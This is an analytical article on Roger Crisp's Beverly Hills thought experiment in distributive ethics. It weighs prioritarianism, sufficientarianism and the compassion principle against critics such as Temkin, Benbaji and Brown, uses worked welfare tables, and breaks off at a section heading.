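# Crisp's Beverly Hills case: does priority to the worse off stop once people have enough?

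## The case and the argument that leads to it

The Beverly Hills case is a thought experiment in the ethics of distribution, the study of who should benefit when not everyone can. The philosopher Roger Crisp devised it in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) to show that, beyond some point, being worse off than others no longer gives anyone a special claim to benefit. He imagines two groups whose lives are already very good, and a supply of fine wine that can go to one group or the other.

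| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

The numbers represent welfare, meaning how good a person's life is for that person, not money. Crisp admitted in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), a reply to one of his critics, that the group names suggest money. The scale stops at 101, the best life anyone can have, though Crisp does not claim that welfare can be measured this precisely.

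A unit on this scale is the same size of benefit wherever it falls. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the lecture that set the terms for most of this debate, makes the assumption explicit. Someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Without that assumption, nobody could ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off. It also rules out the objection that the very rich get less out of one more bottle, because the numbers already include any such difference, and a Super-rich person gains exactly what a Rich person gains. Crisp also asks his readers to treat the wine as a non-trivial good, supplied in some quantity, or to substitute another good.

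### Equality, priority and enough

Crisp aims the case at two established views and offers a version of a third in their place.

Egalitarianism here means the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Many people dislike inequality for its effects, such as envy or some people having power over others. Egalitarians think it is bad even without such effects. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, a reply printed alongside Crisp's article in the journal *Ethics*, Larry Temkin (2003) bases the view on comparative fairness, which concerns how people fare relative to one another. Temkin does not object to inequalities that people deserve, because they are not unfair in this way.

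The priority view, or prioritarianism, holds in Parfit's formulation that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". It is easy to confuse with egalitarianism, because people who hold either view will often help the same person. But a prioritarian gives extra weight to a benefit because the person who gets it is at a low level, and would give it the same weight if nobody else were any better off. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Economists often suppose that each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare the more pounds that person has. Prioritarians similarly claim that each extra unit of welfare adds less moral value the more welfare the person has.

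Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in distribution is that people have enough. Its modern source is Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), which is about money. For Frankfurt, people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". Crisp applies the idea to welfare. The threshold is the level of welfare at which a person has enough.

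Philosophers now usually split the view into two theses, following a 2007 article by Paula Casal. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, defines the positive thesis as the claim that it is morally valuable for people to have enough, and the negative thesis as the claim that once they do, no further distributive criteria apply. These criteria include equality and priority. The Beverly Hills case concerns the negative thesis. If Crisp is right that everyone in it has enough, the case is not evidence for or against the positive thesis.

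### Levelling down

Before the Beverly Hills case, Crisp presents a choice between two outcomes. Two groups of 1,000 people each could both have a welfare level of 50, or one group could be at 10 and the other at 90. The totals are the same, so a utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare alone, has no reason to prefer either. Most people would still favor the equal outcome, and a theory of distribution ought to explain why.

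The egalitarian explanation is that inequality is bad. Crisp tests it on another pair:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect equality | 9 | 9 |
| Slight inequality | 99 | 100 |

The equal outcome removes a one-unit gap but leaves everyone at least 90 units worse off. An egalitarian need not recommend it. Temkin holds that any reasonable egalitarian also cares about things other than equality, and the enormous loss of welfare would presumably outweigh the gain in equality. But if inequality is in itself bad, the equal outcome must be better in one respect, which critics find incredible. Parfit named this the levelling down objection. On the egalitarian view, lowering the better off is in one way good even when nobody gains. In Parfit's example, it would be in one way an improvement to blind the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind.

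The objection does not persuade everybody. Temkin, in a passage that Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but denies that this gives anyone good reason to blind people. Crisp finds this view too hard to accept, and thinks people can care about the badly off without holding it. Suppose there is one holiday in Disneyland to give away. Anya has had a miserable childhood and Bikhu a wonderful one, neither child is responsible for the difference, and they would enjoy the holiday equally. There is a case for giving it to Anya. Someone can accept that case without believing that the gap between the two children is bad in itself, let alone that spoiling Bikhu's childhood to match would be good in any respect.

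That leaves room for the priority view. A prioritarian prefers 50 and 50 to 10 and 90, because the 40 units that the worse-off group gains lie lower on the scale than the 40 that the better-off group loses. A prioritarian also sees no reason at all to favor 9 and 9.

### How much priority?

It is difficult to say how strong the priority should be. Crisp first considers and rejects the absolute priority view, on which the worst-off person always comes first. In his example, one person is at 8.9, a thousand people are at 9.1 and another thousand are at 100. We can raise the worst-off person to 9 or raise the thousand at 9.1 to 100. Crisp imagines that the worst-off person is in quite serious pain and would gain a chocolate, while the thousand are in pain almost as serious. On the absolute priority view, she gets the chocolate and the thousand stay in pain. Crisp calls this almost as absurd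 as levelling down. That seems right, since she is only 0.2 of a unit worse off than the people who lose out.

So the size of the benefits and the number of people who get them must count too. On the weighted priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger the benefit is. Crisp gives a sample table of weights, which fall by one with each step up the scale. He prints only the two ends of the table, and the middle rows below follow from the same rule. A rise of one unit from level *n* has a weight of 101 − *n*.

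| Rise in welfare level | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 99 |
| 80 to 81 | 21 |
| 81 to 82 | 20 |
| 90 to 91 | 11 |
| 91 to 92 | 10 |
| 98 to 99 | 3 |
| 99 to 100 | 2 |
| 100 to 101 | 1 |

The value of a benefit is the sum of the weights of the steps it covers. One unit for a person at level 1 is worth 100. Two units for a person at level 2 are worth 99 + 98 = 197, so the larger benefit is worth more even though its recipient is slightly better off. Three units for a person at level 98 are worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If two people at level 1 could each gain a unit, the total would be 200, and the number of people helped would make it better to benefit the worst off than the person at level 2.

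This is aggregation, which means adding up benefits to different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. It supports helping the thousand people in pain, but it also creates a new problem. Crisp illustrates it with 10 Poor people at level 1 and 15,000 Rich people at level 98. We can either relieve the pain of the Poor, raising each of them to 51, or give each of the Rich a really good chocolate, raising them to 99. The fifty steps from 1 to 51 have weights running from 100 down to 51, which sum to 3,775 for each Poor person and 37,750 for all ten. Each chocolate is worth 3, so 15,000 of them are worth 45,000, which outweighs relieving the pain of the Poor.

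The problem in this case comes from adding up benefits across people, not from giving priority to the worse off. Changing the weights would not help, because as long as a chocolate for a Rich person has any value, chocolates for enough Rich people will outweigh the pain. As Crisp points out, it also would not help to apply extra weight only at the lower levels and count all benefits equally higher up. Plain utilitarianism does worse still. Without weights, the totals are 500 units for the Poor and 15,000 for the Rich, and priority reduces this thirty-to-one advantage for the chocolates to about six to five.

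### The repair, and the wine

Crisp therefore considers a different way of adding up benefits, the number-weighted priority view, which he credits to Jeff McMahan. On this view, the number of beneficiaries matters less the better off they are. The first Rich person's chocolate counts for 3, and each further person's counts for less than the one before, so that the total stays below 37,750.

Such a rule is easy to construct. Suppose that each further person in a group of well-off people counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the one before. The total value of chocolates for people at 98 can then never exceed 3,000, however many of them there are. Relief for even one Poor person is worth more, at 3,775, so the repair works.

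Crisp uses the Beverly Hills case to argue against this repair. That is easy to miss, because the plain weighted priority view already gives the verdict he wants. On his table, a rise from 80 to 82 is worth 21 + 20 = 41, so the total for the ten Rich is 410. (Crisp prints 390 because he starts one step too low, with 20 and 19, but this doesn't affect the verdict.) A rise from 90 to 92 is worth 11 + 10 = 21, so the total for the 10,000 Super-rich is 210,000. A weighted prioritarian would therefore give the wine to the Super-rich. So would a utilitarian, for whom the totals are 20,000 units against 20, as Cholewa (2024) notes in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*. Cholewa also says that the Super-rich should obviously get the wine and that neither egalitarianism nor prioritarianism can justify this intuition. The claim about prioritarianism is wrong for the weighted priority view, which favours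 the Super-rich by about 500 to one.

To get the opposite verdict, Crisp has to assume a number-weighting under which Latour for all 10,000 Super-rich is worth less than Lafite for the ten Rich. The details of the calculation matter somewhat, though he says they do not matter for his purposes. Since one Super-rich person's gain is worth 21, all 10,000 of them would have to count for fewer than 20 people, and nothing in the chocolate case requires such a steep discount. Under the 99.9 per cent rule, their combined gain would still be worth nearly 21,000, so they would get the Latour.

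Crisp's own figures depend on a stipulation, but a prioritarian who accepts the repair still faces the objection, because Crisp could have imagined more Rich people. Under the same rule, the value of giving Latour to the Super-rich never rises above 21,000, whether there are a million of them or a billion. Giving Lafite to 718 Rich people is worth slightly more than that, so a group of 718 or more Rich takes priority over any number of Super-rich, who are only a little better off and would benefit just as much. Any rule that caps the importance of numbers among the well off will have this result for some group of Rich.

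### Two conclusions, and the version that separates them

Crisp moves from a modest conclusion to a strong one within two sentences. The modest conclusion is that the Rich should not automatically win regardless of the numbers. He writes that it seems "somewhat absurd" to give them so much priority that adding up the gains of the Super-rich is ruled out entirely. The strong conclusion is that there should be no priority at all among people at this level, so benefiting the worse off among them does not in itself matter more.

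Temkin calls the second of these claims "much stronger", and points out that neither prioritarians nor egalitarians have to give the Rich absolute priority. They disagree with Crisp about whether the Rich should have any priority simply because they are worse off. Judging that the wine in the original table should go to the Super-rich doesn't settle this disagreement, because a utilitarian, a weighted prioritarian and Crisp would all give it to them.

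Bringing the groups closer in size makes the views come apart:

| Number of Super-rich (against 10 Rich) | Units of welfare, Rich v Super-rich | Value on Crisp's table, Rich v Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 v 20,000 | 410 v 210,000 |
| 15 | 20 v 30 | 410 v 315 |
| 10 | 20 v 20 | 410 v 210 |

With 15 Super-rich, a utilitarian gives them the wine, and a prioritarian who uses Crisp's table gives it to the Rich. But someone who feels sure that the 15 should get it has shown only that the table gives too much priority to the worse off. A prioritarian who counts a gain at 80 as worth 1.2 times the same gain at 90 would also choose the Super-rich, because the gains to the ten Rich would count for 12 and the gains to the Super-rich for 15. Prioritarians can give the same reply whenever there are more Super-rich than Rich, or whenever each of the Super-rich stands to gain more, because a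 slight enough priority will always be outweighed.

When the numbers and the benefits are equal, nothing can outweigh the priority of the Rich, so even the slightest extra weight decides the matter in their favour. Crisp considers this version briefly after the main case, and it still seems to him that nothing can be said for favouring the worse off. He holds that only total welfare matters at this level, so neither distribution is better. If he is right, the weighted and number-weighted priority views are both false, as is every other version on which a benefit always matters more when its recipient is worse off. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the disagreement as one about where the extra weight reaches zero. Prioritarians think this happens only at the best possible life, while sufficientarians think it happens at a lower level of welfare.

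The strong conclusion therefore rests entirely on the equal-numbers version, where Crisp's verdict is an intuition for which he gives no separate argument. The verdict does not follow from the failure of absolute priority. Nor does it follow from the trouble with aggregation, since with ten people on each side there are no large numbers to discount. Crisp tries to give the intuition a foundation by asking whom an impartial and compassionate observer would favour, and his own rule, the compassion principle, confines priority to people below a threshold.

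## Crisp's view: priority ends where compassion ends

An impartial spectator is a hypothetical judge who imagines being in each person's situation and takes nobody's side. Philosophers have used this idea since Adam Smith, and utilitarians usually make the spectator benevolent. A benevolent spectator cares equally about equal amounts of welfare, whoever gets them, and so prefers the outcome with the largest total. Crisp also uses a spectator, but he thinks a truly virtuous one would be compassionate and would therefore care more about people who are badly off.

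Compassion responds to something missing from a person's life, so it has a natural stopping point that benevolence lacks. This lets Crisp explain why priority stops once people have enough. Anya's miserable childhood calls for compassion, which is a reason to give her the holiday. If her childhood had been splendid and Bikhu's slightly better, both would still enjoy Disneyland, but we would have no reason to feel sorry for either of them. A prioritarian has to justify extra concern for the worse off at every level of well-being, and it is hard to say why a life at 99 calls for more concern than a life at 100.

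Crisp uses "compassion" in what he calls a theorized sense, to mean giving special weight to the interests of people who are badly off. Ordinary compassionate people respond most to suffering they witness, or to the troubles of those close to them, which an impartial spectator cannot do. They also feel for a very well-off person with a severe headache. Crisp agrees that the spectator would want to offer a painkiller, but he counts this as "mere" benevolence. He accepts that the argument depends on admiring compassion in this sense, and that a "tough-minded" spectator would lead to quite different principles.

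### The compassion principle

The rule that Crisp draws from this has three clauses:

- Non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it.
- Among people below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are and the larger the benefit is.
- Above the threshold, or where the only benefits below it are trivial, nobody has priority.

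Under the absolute priority in the first clause, no quantity of benefits above the threshold can outweigh a non-trivial benefit below it. Pain relief for ten Poor people therefore takes priority over chocolates for 15,000 Rich ones, since only the Poor are below the threshold. The second clause restates the weighted priority view but limits it to the badly off. The third clause applies to the wine case and leaves open how to choose among people who have enough. Crisp calls utilitarianism "one plausible view" of what to do there.

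### How much is enough?

Crisp considers tying the threshold to needs but decides that this would set it too low. He imagines a society where most people are wealthy and flourishing and a poor minority have everything they need. He argues that compassion still favours transferring something to the poor, even if they would spend it on things nobody could say they needed.

He also considers setting the threshold at a fixed level of welfare, which has an awkward consequence for animals. Suppose the threshold is 5, a contented dog is at 3, and 1,000 people in considerable pain are at 6. We can either raise the people to 20 by relieving their pain or raise the dog to 4 with better biscuits. The compassion principle favours helping the dog. Crisp is prepared to take this result seriously, and says he can feel something like compassion, or perhaps pity, for contented animals.

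Crisp concludes that compassion is appropriate until a being can live a sufficiently good life, which comes close to restating the question. His most specific answer is an intuition that eighty years of high-quality life on Earth is enough for any being, and probably more than enough. He maintains this even when he imagines a universe with trillions of beings who live far better than anyone on Earth.

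Eighty years is a measure of a whole life, but Crisp thinks compassion also depends on how a person is doing now. In one example, Rich's life is at 100 overall, but Rich is at 5 while dying painfully over several days. Poor is at 30 both now and overall. Compassion favours pain relief for Rich. In another example, a cinema ticket would add one unit to either Rich's or Poor's day. Both are at 10 today, Rich because of a very bad headache and Poor because he is always at 10. In this case, compassion favours Poor. Crisp gives no rule for combining the two measures, so it is unclear what his view implies for someone who has enough on one but not the other.

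### Is the threshold arbitrary?

The prioritarian Richard Arneson had already objected that people's capability to flourish varies along a continuum, and that no level on it stands out as "enough". "Why here and not higher or lower?" he asks, in a passage Benbaji quotes in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*. Crisp replies that the spectator provides a principled answer, since the threshold lies where the spectator's compassion ends. Benbaji then asks why compassion should stop at this level and not another, since even a spectator's emotions should have reasons.

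Crisp's changes to the ordinary concept of compassion leave him without a good answer. Ordinary compassion extends to well-off people in pain, but he reclassifies that part as benevolence. When Temkin objected that people also feel compassion for those who deserve to suffer, Crisp said he meant a modified compassion that "tracks" just claims. Benbaji argues that this makes the reasoning circular, because compassion defined this way can't help to show which claims are just. A prioritarian can accept the spectator and say that its compassion extends up to the best possible life. Nothing in the ordinary concept rules that out, and anyone who replies that such compassion fails to track justice is just asserting the sufficientarian conclusion.

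Benbaji seems to be right about this, and one of Crisp's footnotes supports the charge. Crisp declines to make justice the spectator's virtue because he is trying to find out what justice requires in distribution. A compassion that depends on which claims are just has the same defect. The spectator may still be useful for noticing where one's concern runs out, but then the evidence for the threshold is again the intuition about the wine, and the spectator adds no independent support.

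Some arguments for a threshold don't rely on compassion. Many people think that meeting one person's need comes before satisfying another's desire. Benbaji points out that not every need counts, since Bill Gates needs a private jet if he wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice. On Benbaji's account, a need matters morally only if the person would become badly off if it went unmet, which presupposes a line between being badly off and not. This argument has some force, but it supports only a low threshold. Davies (2023), in *What do 'humans' need?*, finds that thresholds based on universal goods tend either to be too low or to fail people with significant cognitive disabilities, and considers an individual threshold of "tolerability" instead. A merely tolerable life is presumably also far below 80.

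### What the wine supports

Benbaji distinguishes two forms of sufficientarianism. In the weak form, priority shrinks as people approach the threshold and reaches zero there. In the strong form, people just below the threshold still have substantial priority, which they lose once they cross it. The compassion principle is an extreme case of the strong form because it gives people just below the threshold absolute priority.

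Suppose the threshold is 80. Crisp's earlier table of weights yields a weak view if the extra weight runs out at 80 instead of at the top of the scale:

| One unit gained from level | Priority view | Weak sufficientarianism | Compassion principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 71 | outranks any gain above 80 |
| 79 | 22 | 2 | outranks any gain above 80 |
| 80 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The Beverly Hills case concerns only people at 80 and above, where weak sufficientarianism and the compassion principle agree. So even if Crisp's intuition is sound, it gives no reason to think that priority falls from absolute to nothing between 79 and 80. As Benbaji argues, the case can support only the weak view.

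Crisp bases his argument for absolute priority on the chocolates example. A weak sufficientarian still adds up benefits across the threshold, so on the weights above, chocolates for more than 27,750 Rich people would outweigh pain relief for the ten Poor. Benbaji instead thinks we react to such cases as we do because the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who get one.

Crisp says something similar about a case in which everyone is below the threshold. One person is in a torture chamber at level 1, and several thousand people with migraines are at 20. The absolute priority in the first clause can't decide between them, since they are all below the threshold. Crisp points out that his principle doesn't fix the weights, so the tortured person can come first if the size of the benefit gets enough weight. But if giving size more weight can put torture ahead of any number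 of migraines, it can also put the pain of the Poor ahead of the chocolates, and absolute priority at a threshold looks unnecessary.

### How high?

Crisp tests his principle on a case with a low threshold, 25:

| | Worst-off person | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 22 | 26 |
| Below | 24 | 26 |
| Above | 22 | 100 |

If two units is a non-trivial benefit, Below is better than Above however many people are in Group 1. With a thousand people in Group 1, a gain of 2 units outranks a total gain of 74,000. On Crisp's table of weights, by contrast, each Group 1 member's rise from 26 to 100 is worth 2,849, while the worst-off person's gain is worth 157. Crisp thinks his verdict is less implausible than it looks once we recognise that compassion stops at the threshold. That defence works only if there is an independent reason to believe compassion stops there.

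With a threshold of 25, someone at 26 also has no stronger claim to a benefit than someone at 98, though the first life is barely good enough and the second is close to the best possible. Crisp can respond that if the worse off of two people above the threshold plainly has the stronger claim, the threshold is too low and should be raised. Benbaji accepts this reply from a weak sufficientarian but not from Crisp, because raising Crisp's threshold extends absolute priority to people who are better and better off.

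If the threshold is 79, the Rich in Beverly Hills, at 80, just have enough. Suppose we can either give one person at 77 enough wine to reach 79 or raise a thousand people from 80 to 100. The compassion principle gives the wine to the one person, so a gain of 2 units takes priority over a total gain of 20,000. But this person is only 3 units worse off than the Rich, who have no special claim on Crisp's view. A weak sufficientarian can set the same threshold without this problem, since someone at 77 has almost no priority left.

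A high threshold also brings back the problem that absolute priority was meant to solve. People at 1 and people at 70 are both below the threshold, where the second clause adds up their benefits. Chocolates for enough people at 70 could then outweigh pain relief for the Poor, unless the weight given to the size of each benefit prevents this.

### Several thresholds

Benbaji goes beyond the weak view and proposes several thresholds, none of them absolute. On this multilevel view, a benefit matters more when its recipient is below more thresholds. The size of the benefit and the number of recipients count at every level, but size counts for more.

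The lowest threshold marks the loss of one's status as a person, and the next marks pain. Suppose a pill could either spare one person a pain that would put them at −1 for a time, or give another person a pleasure that would raise them from 0 to 10. Benbaji would give the pill to the person facing pain. If the pill would instead raise that person from 0 to 1, they would have no priority. The highest threshold is a luxury threshold, which Benbaji takes from the Beverly Hills case. People above it are so well off that any small benefit to them is a luxury, such as another vacation or better wine.

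This eases the dilemma about how high to set the threshold. Someone who lives moderately well still has priority over the Super-rich, because the luxury threshold lies between them. A large benefit above a threshold can also outweigh a small one below it. The drawback is that differences between people who fall between the same two neighbouring thresholds don't matter. Benbaji accepts this in the case of Alice, who has five painful years to live, and Bob, who has three. Both lives are worth living, and a medicine could give either of them one happy year without pain. Bob is worse off, but Benbaji sees no reason to prefer him, since Alice has longer to suffer. Benbaji acknowledges that others may well disagree.

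The luxury threshold seems the least secure of the three. Losing personhood is a change in kind, and so, arguably, is going from pain to no pain. A change in kind is harder to find between 79 and 80, since fine wine is a luxury at both levels. The Beverly Hills case may show that the worse off have no priority above this threshold, but it doesn't show that their priority disappears there suddenly.

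### Less than absolute priority

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, offers another way to keep a threshold without making it absolute. Sufficientarians need only claim that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that the nature of our reasons to benefit them changes once they have it.

Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, also grants that some threshold matters and objects only to absolute (or "lexical") priority, which Knight calls excessive. Suppose the threshold is 100, and two people could either be at 200 and 99 or both be at 100. Absolute priority requires the second outcome, in which one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain one. It would require this even if billions of people each lost 100 units. Absolute priority also overrides fairness among people who have enough. It favours 300, 100 and 100 over 200, 200 and 99, although the second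 person loses half of what they had.

Crisp might reply that a single unit is trivial. Knight answers that the difference between a trivial and a non-trivial benefit may be tiny, and a tiny increase should not turn a benefit that counts for almost nothing into one that outranks any benefit above the threshold. Knight suggests that sufficientarians treat having enough as one weighty goal among others. The weights still need to be chosen carefully, because if a unit below the threshold counts for 101 and a unit above it for 1, the person at 99 still takes priority.

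In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) tries to keep some absolute priority by using two thresholds set far apart. Benefits below the lower threshold have absolute priority only over benefits above the higher one, and all other conflicts are settled by weighing. With thresholds at 25 and 80, the Group 1 members' rise from 26 to 80 could outweigh the worst-off person's two units, but their rise from 80 to 100 could not. Timmer accepts that a minor gain for one person below the lower threshold would outrank an extra year of high-quality life for each of a billion people above the higher one, but adds that such choices seldom arise.

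This view can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that raising a thousand people from 26 to 79 outweighs raising one person from 22 to 24. Timmer allows that large enough benefits to enough people above 80 can outweigh benefits between the thresholds, so suppose also that raising some vast number of people from 80 to 100 outweighs helping the thousand. Absolute priority still puts helping the one person ahead of helping the vast number. Each of the three options is then worse than another, so the view needs some further limit on what can outweigh what.

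### Do the numbers mislead?

Walter Bossert and colleagues gave sufficientarianism a more exact form in 2022, called critical-level sufficientarianism. It ranks outcomes by adding up how far people fall short of the threshold, and it can give larger shortfalls disproportionate weight. The outcome with the smaller total is better, and welfare above the threshold only breaks ties. In Crisp's case, with the threshold at 25, the worst-off person falls short by 1 in Below and by 3 in Above, so the view ranks Below higher.

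A ranking of this kind has no exemption for trivial benefits, and Crisp's exemption leads to inconsistency. Suppose half a unit is trivial and total welfare decides wherever nobody has priority. Someone at 24 could lose half a unit four times, while someone at 50 gains ten units each time. Each step is acceptable under the principle, but the same change made all at once is not, because a loss of two units is not trivial. Dropping the exemption restores consistency, but then even the tiniest gain below the threshold outranks any gain above it, however large.

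Lasse Nielsen has defended sufficientarianism against numerical counterexamples in general. According to Cato and Chung's summary in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025), he argues that critics commit a "numbers fallacy" by relying on "empty numbers" that don't capture the value at stake. People at 24 and 26 look nearly alike because the numbers are close, but if what matters is freedom from deprivation, one of them may have it and the other not.

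Cato and Chung respond that any view on which value jumps at a threshold is discontinuous, whether the threshold concerns welfare, autonomy or something else. They think this matters because nobody can measure welfare precisely. A small error could place Crisp's worst-off person at 22 when they are really at 26, and at 26 the case for putting two units ahead of 74,000 disappears.

Nielsen's defence would also apply to Crisp's own numbers for the Rich and the Super-rich. If numbers above the threshold are empty, a prioritarian can agree that neither group has priority, because neither is worse off in the way that matters. Crisp can't call them empty, since he holds that only total welfare matters there. He could restate the case in words, as a choice between people with splendid lives and people with even better ones. But his critics can do the same, and ask whether a modest benefit to one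 person whose life is almost good enough should come before transforming the lives of a thousand people who have only just enough.

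## The prioritarian replies

Prioritarians don't have to use Crisp's weights. In his table, two units for someone at 80 count for nearly twice as much as two units for someone at 90. A prioritarian who finds that excessive can still hold that the worse off always have some priority. The weights could fall steeply among the badly off and then level out, so that being worse off matters a great deal at 5 and hardly at all at 80.

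### Priority that shrinks without vanishing

One simple rule weights a small gain at 1 divided by the recipient's level. A gain at level 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain at level 10, but a gain at 80 counts only 1.125 times as much as one at 90. To value a larger gain, we add up the weights at each level it passes through, which gives the natural logarithm of the new level divided by the old one. The rise from 80 to 82 is worth ln(82/80), or about 0.0247, and the rise from 90 to 92 is worth about 0.0220. Each Rich person's gain therefore counts only about 12 per cent more than each Super-rich person's. The total is about 0.25 for the ten Rich and 220 for the 10,000 Super-rich, so the rule favours benefiting the Super-rich.

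The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the priority view in a way that allows for this. A prioritarian applies a function to each person's welfare and adds up the results. Each further unit of welfare increases the function's value, but by less than the unit before. This rules out a level at which priority stops, but sets no minimum for how strong the priority must be. The table below includes the square root, which the encyclopedia uses in its examples, and a "halving rule", which gives each small gain a weight of 1 plus an extra amount that is 100 at level 0 and halves every five levels.

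| Rule | Extra weight for a Rich person's wine | Super-rich needed to outweigh 10 Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp's table | 95% | 20 |
| 1/level | 12% | 12 |
| Square root | 6% | 11 |
| Halving rule | 0.1% | 11 |
| No priority | 0% | 11 |

The halving rule gives strong priority where most people want it, since a gain at level 5 counts about 51 times as much as a gain at level 80. But when the choice is between ten Rich people and some number of Super-rich people, the rule gives the same verdict as having no priority at all, unless the numbers are equal. In that case, even a tenth of a per cent more weight is enough to favour the Rich, while Crisp thinks there is no reason to prefer either group.

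We probably can't tell by intuition whether the Rich have almost no priority over the Super-rich or none at all. If the two distributions were equally good, raising the value of the Super-rich's wine from 2 units to 2.001 would make theirs the better distribution, but under the halving rule it would not. Hardly anyone has a clear view about whether it would.

Crisp's best answer is probably that people can often see that a consideration is irrelevant without measuring it, and that this is what he does when he says there is "nothing to be said" for favouring the Rich. He gives equality of height as an example of an equality with no value, and nobody thinks it has a tiny value that we fail to notice. But equality of height is irrelevant however tall people are, whereas Crisp agrees with prioritarians that being worse off matters among the badly off. The reason to favour the worse off therefore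 has to weaken and then disappear as people become better off. Whether it has disappeared by 80 or is only very weak looks like a question of degree, and his intuition doesn't seem precise enough to settle it.

Prioritarians can also appeal to the Pigou–Dalton principle, which implies that moving five units of welfare from someone at 90 to someone at 80, so that both end up at 85, is an improvement. On the 1/level rule, the gain counts about 6 per cent more than the loss, whereas on Crisp's view the two outcomes are equally good if only total welfare matters above the threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if everyone's welfare counts impartially and more is always better, only prioritarian rankings satisfy Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity. Separability means that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it, and continuity means that sufficiently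 small changes in welfare never overturn a ranking.

This result has limited force against Crisp. Weak sufficientarianism, on which priority fades smoothly to zero at the threshold, satisfies both of the other conditions and violates Pigou–Dalton only for transfers between people who have enough. Anyone who shares Crisp's intuition about the wine has already rejected the principle for those transfers.

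Another problem with the 1/level rule is that it favours the chocolates over pain relief more strongly than Crisp's table does. Raising ten Poor people from 1 to 51 is worth about 39, while raising 15,000 Rich people from 98 to 99 is worth about 152. The weights fall so quickly that half the value of each Poor person's relief comes from the first six or so units.

This rule also causes a problem at very low levels, because it considers only the ratio between the old and the new level. Raising someone from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as raising someone else from 40 to 80. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, raises a general version of this problem with "Priority Monsters", who might be as miserable as the worst-off person alive but live indefinitely longer. He argues that prioritarians can't plausibly avoid having to spare such a being a mild headache rather than spare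 an ordinary person many years of misery. Levelling off the weights at the bottom would help, but the very worst off would then have almost no priority over people who are merely very badly off.

### Brown's two steps

Adjusting the weights can't solve the chocolates problem. Brown (2005), in *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, accepts Crisp's objections to the versions of the priority view that Crisp considers, but proposes another that he argues is immune to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it prioritarianism with a lexical, or absolute, threshold. It ranks outcomes in two steps:

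1. Count welfare only up to the threshold, treating everyone above it as if they were exactly at it. Put each person's level through the downward-bending function and add up the results. The outcome with the higher total is better.
2. If those totals are equal, treat everyone below the threshold as if they were exactly at it, and leave the levels above it as they are. Apply the function and add up the results again.

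In the encyclopedia's formalisation, Crisp's kind of sufficientarianism has the same first step. It differs only in the second step, which adds up welfare without the function and so gives no priority to the worse off.

If the threshold is 60, pain relief for the Poor wins at the first step, however many Rich people would get chocolates. In the Beverly Hills case everyone is above 60, so the first step is a tie. With 1/level weights, the second step then favors the 10,000 Super-rich by about 220 to 0.25. This view therefore reaches both of the verdicts that caused trouble for the weighted and number-weighted views, while always giving priority to the worse off. Crisp can object to this version only by appealing to the equal-numbers intuition.

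Brown's view also makes a low threshold easier to defend. With a threshold of 25, someone at 26 still has priority over someone at 98, though that priority is no longer absolute.

If the threshold is low, however, chocolates can still outweigh pain relief above it. If the ten people in pain started at 26 and relief would raise them to 76, then on 1/level weights, chocolates for 1,057 people at 98 would outweigh their relief. Crisp's principle does even worse if it maximises total welfare above the threshold, since 501 chocolates would be enough. Raising the threshold protects the people in pain, but it gives absolute priority to people who are already quite well off.

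Brown's view also shares the abrupt change at the threshold that makes Crisp's so vulnerable. Suppose one person is exactly at the threshold of 25 and a thousand others could be at either 30 or 100. It is clearly better for them to be at 100. But if that would lower the one person to 24.999, the first step requires us to leave the thousand at 30. Brown's view also lacks Crisp's exemption for trivial benefits. I think Brown shows that Crisp's two main cases don't favour sufficientarianism over priority, but this doesn't show that a lexical threshold is plausible.

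### Discounting numbers

Another way to stop the chocolates from outweighing pain relief is to give numbers less weight. Under the 99.9 per cent rule, each further beneficiary counts slightly less than the one before. Applied to Crisp's table of weights, this rule keeps pain relief ahead of the chocolates, but it also lets a large enough group of Rich people take priority over any number of Super-rich.

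The discount has a further problem, which is that the verdict depends on how we divide up the choice:

| Choice | Value for the Rich | Value for the Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Rich or 10,000 Super-rich, all at once | 25,900 | 21,000 |
| 100 Rich or 1,000 Super-rich, in each of ten rounds | 3,900 | 13,300 |

The Rich get the wine if we decide all at once, but the Super-rich get it every time if we decide in ten rounds, even though the people, the wine and the benefits are the same.

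A prioritarian could avoid this by keeping a running count of everyone who has ever benefited. But after 10,000 Super-rich people had received their wine, the next person's gain would be worth less than a thousandth of a point, compared with 21 points for the first. It is hard to see why a person's claim should shrink because strangers benefited years ago. Brown's two steps avoid this problem because they depend only on how well off people end up.

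### Would another good change the verdict?

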